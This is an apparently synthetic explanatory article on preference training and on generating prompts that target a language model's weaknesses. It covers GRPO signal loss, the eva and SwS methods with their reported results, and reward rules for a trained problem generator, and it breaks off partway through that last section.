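# Generating new prompts that target a language model's current weaknesses

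## Why create new prompts for preference collection

Developers use preference training to adjust a language model towards the responses that people prefer. The training data consists of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two or more responses from the model, and a judgement of which response is better. Gathering these comparisons is called preference collection. Each comparison takes money or computing time to collect, and it helps only if the responses differ in quality. As the model improves, its responses to a fixed set of prompts differ in quality less often, which is the main reason to write new prompts that target its current weaknesses.

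### How preference training works

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in three stages with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example responses, and the policy learned to imitate them. The policy then produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores any response. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn higher scores on 31,000 prompts, with no human labelling at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the result reflects the preferences of their own labellers and researchers, which are much narrower than human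 values.

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. The usual assumption is that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is the score. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Labellers choose A about 95% of the time if it scores three points more than B, 73% if it scores one point more, and 50% if the scores are equal.

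*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for the separate reward model. The method, DPO, raises the policy's probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. It gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps an explicit reward. The policy samples a group of responses to each prompt, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. The algorithm computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

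### When a prompt gives no signal

Suppose the policy answers one prompt eight times and a program marks each answer 1 or 0. If the scores are all 1 or all 0, the mean equals every score, and subtracting it leaves zero for each answer. The policy then learns nothing from the prompt, and the computer time is wasted. If four answers are right and four are wrong, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

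| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Size factor of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The size factor comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards and k correct answers out of eight, the update equals √(k(8−k))/8 times the contrast between the correct and wrong answers. The factor is largest when half the answers are correct. It is smaller when only one is correct, but almost all the positive weight then falls on that one response, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that the weight is just as large when the policy reached the right answer by luck.

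Preference pairs have the same weakness. If eight responses have identical scores, there is no better and worse response to pair. A labeller who must choose anyway chooses at random. At the start of DPO training, the two possible labels produce equal and opposite gradients, so the gradients cancel on average over many labellers, and a single label adds only noise.

Safety training can easily produce groups of responses with identical rewards, because a well-behaved policy refuses a harmful request every time. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The proposed explanation is that eight clean refusals all earn a reward of 1, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody counted how many groups had identical rewards.

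If the policy's success rate on a prompt is p, the eight answers in a group are all correct or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. That is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with public success rates for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They estimate that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight. Groups of 64 would reduce the share to 17% but require eight times as many samples. These figures describe a single fixed model, and the training run in the same paper is a simulation with one adjustable number per prompt. But *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter model, reports the same drift in real training, where the proportion of prompts with every answer correct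 kept rising.

Prompts that the policy always fails also provide no training signal. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. A weaker model fails more problems anyway, so the correlation does not establish that the missing signal lowered performance.

When all responses in a group get the same reward, the training signal is zero because each response is scored relative to the others. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every correct answer gets +1 and every wrong answer gets −1, and these groups then change the policy. This fix requires a reward with an absolute meaning, such as the result of checking a math answer. A person who only says which of two responses is better doesn't provide such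 a reward, so the problem remains for preference collection.

### Choosing prompts, generating them, and aiming them

The easiest remedy is to select better from existing prompts. *DAPO* samples more prompts than it needs, discards those with all answers right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Adding this filter to a system that already had several other improvements raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found the opposite. After about 75 steps, the filter held accuracy back, and it increased the compute needed for sampling. The paper suggests that the filter may remove correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. *DAPO* drops whole prompts, so the two papers may not have tested the same procedure. Either way, selection can only postpone the shortage, since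 it adds no new prompts.

Early methods generated new prompts without looking at what the policy got wrong. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 human-written tasks, showed GPT-3 eight at a time as examples, and collected about 52,000 new instructions. Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), took 52,000 instructions of this kind and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds into 250,000. Each rewrite used one of six operations picked at random, such as adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. The method prompted ChatGPT to make instructions "a bit harder" for well-known AI systems in general, without checking whether the model in training, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, could already handle the originals.

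*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists Magpie (2024) among the prompt-synthesis methods that mainly serve supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation. It cites Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) as an example of uniform generation, in which no prompt has priority over another.

In targeted generation, the generator receives evidence of where the policy fails and writes more prompts of that kind. The generator may be a program, a second model or a paid writer trying prompts on a live model. Ye and colleagues' method eva, for example, rewrites the prompts on which the policy's sampled responses differ most in reward. The usual target is the frontier of competence, meaning the prompts that the policy answers well sometimes but not reliably. Harder prompts are therefore not always better. As the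 table shows, a prompt that goes from eight correct answers to none is still useless.

### The common loop and where it fails

Targeted methods differ a good deal in their machinery, but most of them repeat five steps:

1. Measure the policy on existing prompts.
2. Write new prompts in the light of the results.
3. Check that the new prompts make sense.
4. Label the policy's responses to them.
5. Update the policy, and start again.

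Measuring a policy's weakness on a prompt usually means sampling several responses and computing either the success rate or the reward gap, which is the best reward in the sample minus the worst or the average. Small samples make these estimates unreliable. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, a sample of eight responses will contain no successes about two-thirds of the time, and the prompt will look the same as one the policy can never solve. A reward gap can also come from an error in the reward model rather than a weakness in the policy.

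The writing step tends to produce the same few kinds of prompt. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a position paper on models that generate their own training tasks, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models for 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the most varied model produced 12. The 175 seed tasks from *Self-Instruct* contain 20 by the same measure. Prompting with the whole seed set raised the figure to 29, so the choice of seed prompts matters a great deal, and any bias in them carries over into the generated prompts. New prompts may also move away from the target distribution, the prompts that the policy will receive in use.

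Checks on generated prompts have to remove nonsensical prompts without removing difficult ones. In a sample of 200 items from *Self-Instruct*, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the items had a valid instruction, input and output. Evol-Instruct filters its output with four rules, one of which discards an instruction when ChatGPT's reply is under 80 words and contains the word "sorry". This rule removes impossible requests, but it would also remove good prompts that expose a weakness in ChatGPT, so it is poorly suited to a method that looks for weaknesses.

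Labelling errors do the most harm when responses are close in quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often a noisy judge, here a language model that scores responses, turns a positive advantage into a negative one. By its formula, in a group of eight, a response that is truly better than average by one standard deviation of the judge's error gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time, and this rises to 39% for a response better by a quarter of that amount. GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Eight equally good responses should produce no update, and under an exact checker they would produce none. But if a reward model scatters their scores between 0.71 and 0.73, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives them advantages about as large as those of a real 4–4 split, so the prompt adds noise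 to training.

Judges also make systematic mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested several on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 picked the better response 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36%; with a written rubric, both reached 75%. The comparisons target known biases, so the judges presumably do better on ordinary pairs. Still, a generator that writes prompts wherever the scores differ cannot by itself tell whether the responses differ in quality or only in formatting.

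Each policy update makes the earlier measurements out of date. Prompts at the right level for last week's policy may be too easy for this week's, and Yu and colleagues note that stored prompts keep using training capacity after they stop being useful. Repeating the loop more often keeps the prompts current but requires more sampling.

### Who supplies the labels

Labels can come from people, reward models, judges or automatic checkers. Ouyang and colleagues paid contractors. Ye and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human preference. *DAPO* compares the final answer with a known integer. Some mathematics experiments have no answer key and instead treat a pseudo-label, the answer that most of the policy's own samples agree on, as correct.

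Most recent experiments on prompt generation use no human labels. Yu and colleagues surveyed the self-play literature and found it concentrated in fields where correctness can be verified, above all mathematics and programming. Researchers favor these fields because an automatic checker costs almost nothing per label, but the results are then limited as evidence about collecting preferences from people. In Ouyang and colleagues' pipeline, new prompts could be added either to the comparisons that people rank or to the prompts on which a finished reward model scores the policy. Nearly all the recent evidence concerns the second option or its equivalent with a checker. It doesn't show whether people can reliably compare two responses to a prompt that is hard for the policy, such as two long arguments with different mistakes, or whether the extra information would justify the extra time. Ye and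 colleagues also acknowledge a problem with the second option, which is that a generator can write prompts unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model then needs further training too.

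## Rewriting the prompts a policy handles badly

The most direct way to target a policy's weaknesses is to have a language model write variations on prompts that the policy handles badly. Methods differ in what they count as handling a prompt badly. eva, a method from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, chooses prompts on which the policy's responses range from good to poor and rewrites them one at a time. SwS, from Microsoft and three academic institutions, chooses mathematics problems that the policy keeps getting wrong and writes new problems on the same topics.

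### One round of eva

The name stands for Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play. Asymmetric self-play is training in which one player sets tasks and the other attempts them. Here a generator sets the prompts and the policy answers them. In the basic version, Ye and colleagues run each round as follows:

1. The policy writes six responses to each of 10,000 prompts.
2. A reward model scores every response.
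3. A program computes each prompt's reward gap.
4. The program draws 2,500 seed prompts, giving each prompt a chance proportional to its gap.
5. A language model rewrites each seed four times in succession, to make it deeper or to take it somewhere new.
6. The program assembles the next training set, of which 80% is rewritten prompts and 20% is originals.
7. The policy answers the new set, the reward model scores the answers, and the best and worst answer to each prompt form a preference pair for DPO or a similar algorithm.

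For a prompt with n responses and rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the two forms of the gap are:

- best minus worst: max(rᵢ) − min(rᵢ)
- best minus average: max(rᵢ) − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

Ye and colleagues use the best-minus-worst gap for offline training, in which the policy learns from responses collected before the round starts. They use the best-minus-average gap for online training, in which the policy produces fresh responses at every step. They chose these gaps because they gave the best results, but each gap also fits its training algorithm. DPO trains on the best and worst responses, and the best-minus-worst gap is the difference in reward between them. Online algorithms such as RLOO compare each response's reward with the average reward of the others, much as GRPO does.

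The gap is a proxy for regret, which is the reward the best possible policy would get minus the reward the current policy gets. Nobody knows what the best possible policy would write, so the method uses the best response in the sample instead.

*Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, describes the same procedure and samples the original prompts uniformly, regardless of their gaps. Including the originals in every round probably limits how far the training set can drift from human-written prompts.

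### Which prompt would each signal rewrite?

Instead of using the reward gap, a developer could rewrite the prompts with the lowest average reward, or those whose rewards vary most. Suppose the policy answers four prompts five times each, and the reward model scores each answer from 0 to 10.

| Prompt | Rewards | Mean | Variance | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
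| B | 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 | 5.6 | 8.64 | 6 | 2.4 |
| C | 1, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 6.6 | 7.84 | 7 | 1.4 |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 4.00 | 5 | 4.0 |

Each signal ranks a different prompt first. A developer who looks for low average reward would rewrite A, which the policy fails every time. Variance is highest for B, where the responses split into two groups. The best-minus-worst gap is largest for C, which the policy usually answers well but occasionally answers badly. The best-minus-average gap is largest for D, which the policy rarely gets right.

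Eva draws seeds at random in proportion to the gap, so it doesn't always take the top prompt. With the best-minus-worst gap, C has a 39% chance on each draw, B 33% and D 28%. With the best-minus-average gap, D has a 51% chance, B 31% and C 18%. Prompt A is never drawn with either gap. If a developer weighted prompts by one over their mean reward, A would have a 60% chance on each draw.

A prompt that scored 9 five times would also have a gap of zero, so the gap cannot distinguish a prompt the policy has mastered from one it always fails. The true regret on A could be large, since a better policy might score 8, but the sample contains no such response. Leaving A out still makes sense because eva's rewriting instructions call for prompts that are harder or about equally complex, and a harder version of A would produce five more failures. An easier version might help the policy improve, but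 eva has no instruction for writing one.

Ye and colleagues compared several signals by training a separate model with each and testing it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions drawn from real users' queries. The score is the percentage of questions on which a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to an older GPT-4's answer. All the runs started from a model that scored 51.6.

| How the program weights seed prompts | Arena-Hard score |
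|---|---|
| Best-minus-worst gap | 60.1 |
| Best-minus-average gap | 60.0 |
| Best minus second-best reward | 60.0 |
| High average reward | 58.5 |
| Low average reward | 56.7 |
| Variance of rewards | 54.8 |
| Small gap (one over best minus worst) | 52.3 |

The three gap measures scored about the same in this test. Rewriting prompts with small gaps barely improved results. Choosing seeds with low average reward, the most literal reading of "prompts the policy handles badly", did worse than choosing seeds with high average reward, and slightly worse than choosing them at random, which scored 57.5.

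The poor result for variance is puzzling. With six responses, the variance always lies between one-twelfth and one-quarter of the squared best-minus-worst gap, so the two signals should broadly agree on which prompts to favor. Yet Ye and colleagues report only a weak correlation between them. Variance may have scored lower because it grows with the square of the gap. A prompt with twice the gap would be about four times as likely to become a seed, so the generator would work from a narrower set of prompts. Chance may also have contributed, since each signal has only one score, and with 500 questions the standard error of a score near 60 is roughly two points. The scores can therefore show large differences between signals, but they can't reliably rank signals that finished a point or two apart.

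Drawing seeds at random with probability proportional to the gap scored 60.1, and taking the prompts with the largest gaps scored 59.5. This difference is within the margin of error, but random drawing has the advantage of bringing in more kinds of prompt.

### What the rewriter does

The offline experiments used rewriting instructions from Evol-Instruct. Of its operations, the first four in the table below add depth, and one adds breadth by creating a new prompt inspired by the old one. Ye and colleagues also provide a longer list, which the table shows in full. The examples in the right-hand column are invented, and all start from the prompt "How do vaccines work?"

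| Operation | Instruction to the rewriter | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints (depth) | Add requirements that change how a model must respond | Explain how vaccines work in 100 words, without using the word "immune" |
| Deepening (depth) | Ask for a more layered answer | How do vaccines work, and why does protection fade for some diseases? |
| Concretizing (depth) | Replace general concepts with specific ones | How does the measles vaccine work in a one-year-old child? |
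| Reasoning (depth) | Require several explicit steps | Trace each step from an injection to protection, and justify the order |
| Expansion (depth) | Add perspectives or related scenarios | Compare how live and mRNA vaccines work |
| Persona (breadth) | Rewrite as a user with a different background | I'm a nurse. What should I tell parents who ask how vaccines work? |
| Shift-in (breadth) | Move to another topic in the same field | How do antibiotics work? |
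| Shift-out (breadth) | Move to a different field with similar reasoning | How does antivirus software recognize a new threat? |
| Mix (breadth) | Combine the idea with another field | How would an economist decide who gets a scarce vaccine first? |
| Abstract (breadth) | Remove details and keep the general intent | How can exposure to a weak threat prepare a system for a strong one? |

A depth rewrite must be somewhat harder for language models than the original prompt but about the same length. A breadth rewrite must be similar to the original in both length and complexity. Both must be reasonable and sound as though a person wrote them.

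The rewriter is given only the seed prompt and the instruction, without the policy's responses or their scores, so it has no information about what went wrong. If the policy answers a tax question badly because it makes arithmetic mistakes, the rewriter may add a word limit, which makes the question harder without adding practice in arithmetic. Eva therefore targets weaknesses only through its choice of seeds. Ye and colleagues call this the main weakness of the default method and suggest giving the rewriter the rewards or a written critique of the responses. They also note that rewriting from one seed at a time may limit variety.

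Repeated rewriting can also lose the original task. One example in their appendix starts with a request to write a distributed transaction manager, software that keeps several databases consistent, in C#. The first three rewrites stay on that subject and add requirements such as comments and unit tests. The fourth asks for a flowchart and a Java program for managing microservices, the small separate programs that make up some online services. Both tasks involve software, but a policy that struggles with the first may have no trouble with the second. The basic algorithm doesn't check for this before training on the rewritten prompt. It measures the gap on the seed beforehand, but measures the rewritten prompt's own gap only when choosing seeds for the next round.

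The wording of the rewriting instructions had a modest effect. A version that asked only for greater complexity scored 60.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 60.1 for the default and 58.7 for one that asked for higher quality. A version of *Self-Instruct*, which writes each variation independently instead of rewriting in a chain, scored 57.2. Ye and colleagues also tried generating several rewrites of a prompt, scoring them for complexity and quality, and continuing from the best one. The complexity and quality scores still depend only on the prompt, so a prompt can score high on both without including anything the policy handles badly.

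Ye and colleagues name two default models for rewriting prompts: Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and Gemma-2-9B-it, the model they were training. They don't say which one they used for their main results. If Gemma rewrote the prompts, the only outside help came from the reward model. If Gemini did, a stronger model wrote the new prompts, though Gemma still wrote all the responses it learned from.

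### The online version

The online version of eva rewrites prompts throughout training to keep its reward gaps more current, and it stores the prompts in a buffer that holds 3,200.

Training starts with a warm-up phase on the original prompts, in batches of eight. After each batch, the generator writes four new versions of each of the four prompts with the largest gaps, adding 16 prompts to the buffer. Once the buffer is full, half of each batch comes from the buffer and half comes from the originals. The originals are chosen at random, while buffer prompts with larger gaps are more likely to be chosen. The generator keeps adding new versions, and the program removes the oldest prompts and those the policy has already trained on. When the originals run out, training continues on the buffer alone. The generator then writes two versions of each of the four best prompts in a batch, so eight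 new prompts replace the eight just used.

The half-and-half mix scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard, slightly better than the 61.3 when a quarter of each batch came from the buffer and the 62.0 when three-quarters did. In the last phase, no original prompts are left to mix in, and every new prompt is derived from earlier rewrites.

### Results on Arena-Hard

Ye and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-it as the policy, a 9-billion-parameter Google model already trained to follow instructions. It scored 41.3 on Arena-Hard at the start. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of mostly human-written prompts. The rewards came from ArmoRM-8B, a public reward model. The six training algorithms tested included SPPO, SimPO and ORPO, which are offline alternatives to DPO, and OAIF, an online version of DPO.

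| Algorithm | Without eva, 10,000 prompts | With eva | Training behind the eva score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | A second round of 10,000 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | A second round of 10,000 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | A second round of 10,000 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | A second round of 10,000 |
| RLOO | 52.6 | 57.3 | 10,000 prompts in total |
| RLOO | 52.6 | 62.4 | 30,000 prompts in total |
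| OAIF | 52.1 | 55.0 | 10,000 prompts in total |
| OAIF | 52.1 | 61.7 | 30,000 prompts in total |

The two main results are the rise from 51.6 to 60.1 with DPO and from 52.6 to 62.4 with RLOO. Both compare models with different amounts of training. The DPO model that scored 60.1 had two rounds of training, one more than the model that scored 51.6. When the second round used new human prompts instead, the score was 59.8. For RLOO, the run with eva used three times as many prompts. With equal numbers of prompts, the gain falls from 9.8 points to 4.7, which is still sizable for a method that needs no additional human prompts.

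Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO with eva rose from 8.66 to 8.90, mostly because of better second answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, its win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5%, but its length-corrected win rate, which adjusts for judges' bias towards length, rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%. The model's answers on Arena-Hard also became about 13% longer on average, so some of the offline gain may reflect longer answers. The online RLOO run improved more on the length-corrected AlpacaEval score, from 54.2% to 61.0%.

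The gains shrank over three successive rounds of eva with DPO, which scored 60.1, 62.0 and 62.2. Ye and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including that the policy finds it harder to produce a good response as the prompts get harder. In one small test of this idea, they had the policy improve its best response before they used it in the preference pair. That raised the first-round score from 60.1 to 61.9, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

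### How eva changed the prompts

To see how rewriting had changed the prompts, Ye and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, to rate 10,000 prompts from each round on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Prompt set | Complexity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback prompts | 2.90 | 3.18 |
| After one round | 3.84 | 3.59 |
| After two rounds | 3.92 | 3.63 |
| After three rounds | 3.98 | 3.73 |

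Nearly 90% of the rise in complexity came in the first round. The rewriter had instructions to make prompts harder, so complexity would probably have risen whichever seeds the program chose. The ratings confirm that the rewriter made prompts more complex, but they provide little evidence of whether the new prompts matched the policy's weaknesses.

The growing share of prompts about mathematics and coding over the rounds is better evidence of targeting. In the original set, the category with the lowest average reward also had the largest average gap, so drawing seeds by gap would favor it. The policy's MT-Bench ratings for mathematics, coding and reasoning then improved gradually. However, the reward model may spread its scores more widely on some subjects, and the program would then favor those subjects even if the policy were no weaker at them.

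The improvement did not carry over to separate mathematics tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the DPO model scored 24.6% before eva and 24.3% after it, and on GSM-Plus, a set of variations on those problems, it fell from 18.5% to 18.0%. Scores this low are surprising for a 9-billion-parameter model, and the automatic grading may have missed correct answers. The results are therefore only weak evidence against eva, but they do not support the idea that more mathematics prompts made the policy better at mathematics.

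### Diagnosing weaknesses by topic

eva decides prompt by prompt, and it passes over anything the policy always fails. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, start from failures instead. SwS stands for Self-aware Weakness-driven problem Synthesis. It treats a failed problem as evidence of a weak topic and then writes other problems on that topic at a level where the policy sometimes succeeds.

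The first step is to find the failures. Liang and colleagues train the policy for 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers, and record its accuracy on each problem every time it goes through the set. A problem counts as a weakness if it meets two conditions:

- the policy's accuracy on it never reaches 50%;
- the accuracy trends downwards over time.

The procedure diagnoses weaknesses during training because an untrained model fails many problems for superficial reasons that a little reinforcement learning fixes. It flagged 1,905 of 17,545 problems for the largest policy, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

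The formula as printed would leave out a problem on which the policy scores zero every time, because accuracy on it has no downward trend. Liang and colleagues presumably meant to include such problems, since they describe the measure as covering problems that the policy consistently fails. However, the formula would count a problem as a weakness if its accuracy slipped from 45% to 35%, even though that problem still gives a useful training signal.

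Next, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, lists the mathematical concepts behind each failed problem. The program groups these by category, such as algebra or geometry, and divides the budget for new problems in proportion to each category's failure rate:

new problems for a category = total budget × (failure rate of the category ÷ sum of all failure rates)

These experiments use a budget of one million problems. If the failure rates were 30% in algebra, 15% in geometry and 5% in number theory, the three categories would get 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 problems.

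For each new problem, the program picks a few concepts from one category, favoring those that often occur together or have similar meanings. This makes meaningless combinations less likely, though it also steers the generator towards familiar ones. Llama then plans how to combine the concepts and writes a competition-level problem with a single answer. It must avoid proofs, multiple-choice questions and questions with several parts, because a program cannot easily check their answers.

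The new problems go through three checks before training:

1. Llama and a second large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rate each problem several times for accuracy, solvability and coverage of the concepts. This was the strictest check and removed 78% of the problems that reached it.
2. A reasoning model solves each problem several times. The most common answer becomes the reference answer, and the program discards the problem if fewer than half the attempts agree on it.
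3. The policy attempts each problem several times. The program keeps those on which its accuracy is between 25% and 75%.

Liang and colleagues then add 40,000 of the surviving problems to the original set and train the policy for another 600 steps.

One of their examples shows that a new problem can be only loosely related to the original. The policy failed a problem about two points on opposite sides of a triangle in three-dimensional space, and the concepts extracted from it include "Properties of equilateral triangles" and distance formulas in three dimensions. One resulting problem asks for the distance from a point to the center of a circle, given two tangents. The policy solves it half the time, so it suits training, but it involves only a flat figure and gives no practice in the spatial reasoning that the original required.

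Another new problem in the same example is impossible, because it places D at the midpoint of a triangle's side and then makes one half of that side three units longer than the other. It still has a reference answer, 15/2, which the policy never gave. The accuracy check would therefore remove the problem, but it would also remove a valid problem that was too hard for the policy.

### How much SwS gained

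The comparison model trained on the original problems for the same number of steps. Liang and colleagues report the average score on eight mathematics benchmarks. Two of these are the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American competition, and each has only 30 problems. The reported average uses a single run on each exam. The last column gives the gain recalculated with the paper's averages over 32 AIME runs.

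| Policy | Original problems only | With SwS | Reported gain | Gain with 32 AIME runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9 | 58.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The difference between the single-run and 32-run gains is largest for the 32-billion-parameter model. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 6.7% to 40.0% in a single run, but from 24.6% to 31.8% over 32 runs. The gains remain substantial for the three larger models.

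SwS also helped the 7-billion-parameter policy solve problems it had failed before. It solved up to 20% more of those problems than the comparison model in intermediate algebra, one of its weakest areas, and about 5% more in geometry and precalculus. The policy saw each original problem only a quarter as often during the second stage, so it probably didn't improve by memorizing them.

The main comparison can't show how much of the gain came from targeting weak topics, because 40,000 new problems on random topics might also have helped. Liang and colleagues tested targeting more directly in a separate experiment. They took the 40,000 problems in the Big-Math collection that were most similar to the policy's failures within each category, and compared them with 40,000 chosen at random. The policy trained on the targeted set reached higher accuracy. The other policy soon solved most of its random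 problems on every attempt, and those problems then provided no training signal. This supports using failures to choose topics, but it doesn't show whether writing new problems works better than finding similar ones in a large collection.

The policy also relies on other models to improve. Llama wrote the problems, and for the largest policy a strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, supplied the answers. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did every job itself, the reported gain was only 1.2 points, or 0.4 with the 32-run AIME averages. That model rated its own problems generously and answered nearly half of them correctly on every attempt. Liang and colleagues conclude that the problems were probably too easy.

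The answers may not need such a strong model. In another test, Liang and colleagues used a weaker model to supply them and estimated its reliability on 500 problems with known answers. A single attempt was right 80.6% of the time. On 407 of the problems, most of the weaker model's attempts agreed and the policy gave the same answer at least a quarter of the time. The weaker model was right on 97.5% of these. Requiring agreement filters out wrong answers because the two models seldom make the same mistake, but it also removes about a fifth of the problems, probably including many of the hardest.

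Liang and colleagues also compared easy, medium and hard sets of new problems, defined by how many of eight attempts the policy got right. The easy set (five to seven correct) produced the fastest early progress but then stopped helping. The hard set (one to four correct) improved the policy more slowly but kept improving it the longest.

### What each method keeps and what it misses

eva keeps most of the seed prompt when it rewrites for depth. The subject and the basic task remain, along with additional demands, so the new prompt has a fair chance of exposing the same weakness. Rewriting for breadth keeps much less, sometimes only the style of reasoning. SwS keeps a category and a few concept names and discards the rest of the problem, including whatever made it difficult. A policy that can't picture a solid shape and one that makes algebra slips halfway through a geometry problem would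 get new problems from the same list of concepts.

SwS partly makes up for this by testing the policy on the new problems before training on them. A loosely related problem can still be useful if the policy solves it half the time. In eva's basic version, the seed is at the edge of what the policy can do, but the rewritten prompt may not be. If six responses to the seed scored from 2 to 8 and an extra constraint makes all six score 2, the rewritten prompt is no longer useful, but the policy still trains on it. SwS's accuracy range would not transfer directly to open-ended writing, where no answer is simply right or wrong, but a developer could measure the reward gap of each rewritten prompt and drop those below some threshold. This would require generating and scoring another set of responses for each candidate.

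The two methods also have different limits. eva works with any prompt a reward model can score, including essays and advice, but it rarely or never draws the prompts that the policy fails every time. It also relies on accurate scores, since a prompt with six wrong answers that all score highly is treated as one the policy has mastered. SwS can start from persistent failures, but it needs problems with checkable answers, a sensible set of categories, and models that can write and solve problems at the right level. Liang and colleagues doubt that the problems Llama writes are hard enough for the most difficult benchmarks. They plan to try a reward model in place of checkable answers, which would extend SwS to other kinds of task but expose it to the same scoring errors as eva.

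Both methods can only find weaknesses that appear in the initial prompts. If no seed involves contract law, eva could reach it only by changing the subject at random, and SwS would have no failed problem to extract the concept from. The generator in both methods also follows fixed instructions, so it never learns which of its earlier prompts helped the policy.

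## Training a generator to write problems of the right difficulty

eva and SwS rely on generators that follow fixed instructions, but reinforcement learning can train the generator as well. The generator writes a batch of problems, the policy attempts them, and a rule turns the policy's results into a reward for each problem. The update then makes problems like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Over many updates, the generator comes to write whatever the rule rewards, which may include things its designers didn't want, such as questions with no answer.

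The idea comes from asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017 with a task-setter called Alice and a solver called Bob. OpenAI applied it to robotic manipulation in 2021. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes the robotics version as rewarding Alice when Bob fails and Bob when he succeeds. As Bob improves, Alice has to find harder tasks, so the difficulty rises automatically. Alice sets each task by carrying it out first, which guarantees that it is possible. But a language model can write a question that it cannot answer, or one that nobody can, so language-model versions need another safeguard against impossible problems.

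### How the reward rule decides what the generator writes

Most rules depend on the policy's success rate on a problem, p. Four of them are:

- **Reward for failure:** 1 − p.
- **Absolute Zero:** 1 − p, except that the reward is 0 when p is 0 or 1.
- **R-Zero:** 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the agreement rate, or the share of the policy's answers that match its most common answer.
- **Learnability:** p(1 − p).

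The table shows the reward for problems of different difficulty. The R-Zero row uses the agreement rate as the success rate, but the two are equal only when the policy's most common answer is correct.

| Rule | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for failure | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
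| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

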